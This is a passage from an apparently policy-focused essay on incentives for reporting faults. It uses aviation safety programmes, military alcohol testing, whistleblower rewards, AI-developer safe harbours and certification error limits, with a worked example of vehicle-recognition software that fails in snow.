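But such reports are hard to make anonymous. To win over the aviation organisations, the FAA agreed to leave airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. A software report without the product's name and version would be nearly useless, and if only one company sells vehicle-recognition software to the army, leaving out its name would not hide its identity. An independent recipient can therefore protect the sergeant who sends the report much better than it can protect the vendor.

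The other weakness is that a recipient who doesn't know or won't say who is unfit can't take that person off duty. The FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program offers a compromise. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee of the regulator, the employer and the union or another employee representative reviews each report. If all three accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee usually decides how to correct the problem. The regulator learns what happened, but the employee has to report before knowing whether the committee will accept the report.

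### Records that nobody has to volunteer

Automatic recording removes the individual's choice about whether to disclose a problem. Airlines with an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme collect data from ordinary flights, so an unusually steep descent is recorded whether or not the pilot mentions it. Under a rule described by the Department of Transportation, the FAA will not use this data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline gives the FAA combined data to watch for trends. Participation is voluntary, so without protection from punishment some airlines might not collect the data.

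Random drug tests serve a similar purpose for people, but the armed forces have no comparable test for problem drinking. The alcohol review describes a study of soldiers back from Iraq and Afghanistan, in which nearly 29% gave questionnaire answers that indicated risky drinking. Interviewers referred only 29% of those soldiers for follow-up, even though the soldiers had been candid about their drinking, so collecting more information would not have been enough.

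An Air Force programme that combined group sessions on alcohol with random breath tests had better results. Alcohol-related incidents fell by 45% at the first base and by 16% when the Air Force extended the programme to four training bases. The figures don't separate the effect of the tests from that of the sessions, and trainees may respond differently from missile crews. Still, the results suggest that routine checks can reduce a problem that people have good reason to hide.

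A certifier could require every copy of the vehicle-recognition program to send its images and labels directly to a store that the vendor can't alter. The certifier could then compare a random sample with what observers on the ground saw. This would expose even mistakes that an operator never noticed. The army might object that the images are secret, and someone would have to pay for the checking. A vendor might also resist if every recorded error could lead to a fine, so the FAA's distinction between deliberate acts and ordinary errors would help here too.

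### Penalties for concealment and rewards for insiders

Whistleblowers can make penalties for concealment more effective by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose ten engineers know about the snow problem, and each has a 1% chance of telling the certifier. The chance that at least one tells is about 10%, and the vendor's expected loss from silence is $1.9 million, far below the $6 million it would lose by reporting. If protection from dismissal raised each engineer's chance to 4%, the chance that at least one tells would be about 34%. Silence would then cost the vendor an expected $6.7 million, which is more than it would lose by reporting.

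US car-safety law goes further and lets NHTSA pay insiders a share of large penalties. In 2021 the agency awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported the company's handling of engine defects. Hyundai had fired him in 2016, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. Kim waited about five years for the award, and few engineers can count on such a payment.

Companies can respond by telling fewer people about a problem. If only three engineers knew about the snow problem, even a 4% chance of each disclosing it would give a combined chance of about 12%, and the vendor would go back to staying silent. The secrecy could also keep the people best able to repair the fault from learning about it.

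Whistleblower rewards would be harder to use in a missile capsule. Two officers on alert together need to trust each other, and a bonus for reporting a crewmate could lead to false accusations. Protection from retaliation carries less of that risk.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for people who report in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or close the accounts of outside researchers who test their models in good faith. This would make it easier for outsiders to find faults, but would not directly reward a company for admitting its own.

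The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closer to making it safer for developers to report a problem than to hide it. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their products. To keep this protection, a developer would have to publish documentation about its model and update it soon after discovering a significant new way the model fails. A developer that hid such a failure would risk losing the protection. The objection is that injured people might be unable to recover their losses from the developer, so the developer would have less reason to prevent the errors.

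Aviation also has a scheme for companies, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which gives airlines and manufacturers incentives to identify, report and correct their own violations. It protects the public better than a simple amnesty would because a company has to correct the problem as well as admit it.

But waiving a fine may do little to get a vendor with a large fleet to report. Suppose the vendor in the fleet example faced a $2 million fine for the snow problem on top of the $6 million it would lose while all 200 copies were out of use. With the fine waived, reporting would still cost $6 million. If each unit had a 1% chance of revealing the problem to the certifier, silence would cost an expected $3.6 million, so the vendor would stay silent. To change that, the certifier would have to reduce the vendor's loss from the grounding.

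### Approvals that allow for errors

One way to encourage reporting is to decide in advance how many errors an approved system may make and what will happen if it makes more. The vendor could then report individual errors without fearing that each would reopen the approval. For the vehicle-recognition program, the certifier might check 400 labels and act only if more than 30 were wrong. A program with the approved error rate of 5% would fail this test about once in 100 tries, while one with an error rate of 12.5% would almost always fail.

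A single allowance for all conditions can also hide a serious fault. Suppose it snows on one day in five, and the program gets 12.5% of labels wrong in snow but only 3% in other weather. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 12.5% + 0.8 × 3%, or 4.9%, which is within the limit even though the program is unreliable in snow. The approval therefore needs separate limits for the conditions that matter, and the certifier has to identify those conditions in advance.

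When a system exceeds its limit, the certifier can restrict its use instead of grounding it, as in the earlier example of a ban on use in snow. The certifier may not know at first whether snow is the cause, since the program might have trouble with any pale background. The certifier could first ban use in all bad weather, then relax the ban as tests revealed the cause. If bad weather came on two days in five, the vendor would lose $2.4 million over 30 days, still less than the $3.6 million expected cost of silence.

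Faster approval of repairs would also reduce the loss. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get a plan of future changes approved, then make those changes without a new application. If a similar plan cut retraining and retesting from 30 days to five, grounding the whole fleet would cost the vendor $1 million. The certifier should still require the vendor to announce any fault it repairs this way.

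### Lenience and unfit people

Suspending people only for cause can leave an unfit person on duty, because a commander may hear about a problem and wrongly decide that it is harmless. But a strict rule also leaves people on duty if it frightens them into silence. Suppose a strict commander suspends everyone who reports a problem, and a lenient one suspends only those he judges unfit. If everyone with a serious problem is in fact unfit, the lenient rule removes more unfit people when

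a × (1 − m) > b

Here a is the number of unfit people who report under the lenient rule, m is the share of them that the commander wrongly keeps on duty, and b is the number who report under the strict rule. In a unit with ten unfit members, two of whom would report to the strict commander, the lenient commander can make the following mistakes without doing worse than the strict one.

| Unfit members who report to the lenient commander | Share he can wrongly keep on duty before the strict rule does better |
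|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |

If lenience brought in eight reports, even a commander with poor judgement would make the unit safer. If it brought in only one extra report, he would have to be right about at least two-thirds of the people who reported. Nobody has measured how much reporting rose after the nuclear reforms, so it is unclear whether suspending only for cause has made the force safer. The answer could also depend on the problem, since one missed case of psychosis might do more harm than several missed cases of insomnia.

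Several other remedies largely avoid this trade-off because they make removal less painful without making it less likely. A doctor who reports only duty limitations can still take an operator off alert. Banning the program in snow removes the known danger and keeps the program available on clear days. Random checks find problems without requiring anyone to be treated leniently. Waiving punishment for a late report is also fairly safe, as long as the commander or certifier can still act on what the report reveals.

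Commanders could also stop giving suspended people unpleasant jobs, and the services could assign enough staff to cover for them. In the earlier example of a base that needed 100 security staff on duty, assigning 112 instead of 108 would have left about 100 available even with a tenth suspended. The four extra people would cost money, but their colleagues would not lose days off.
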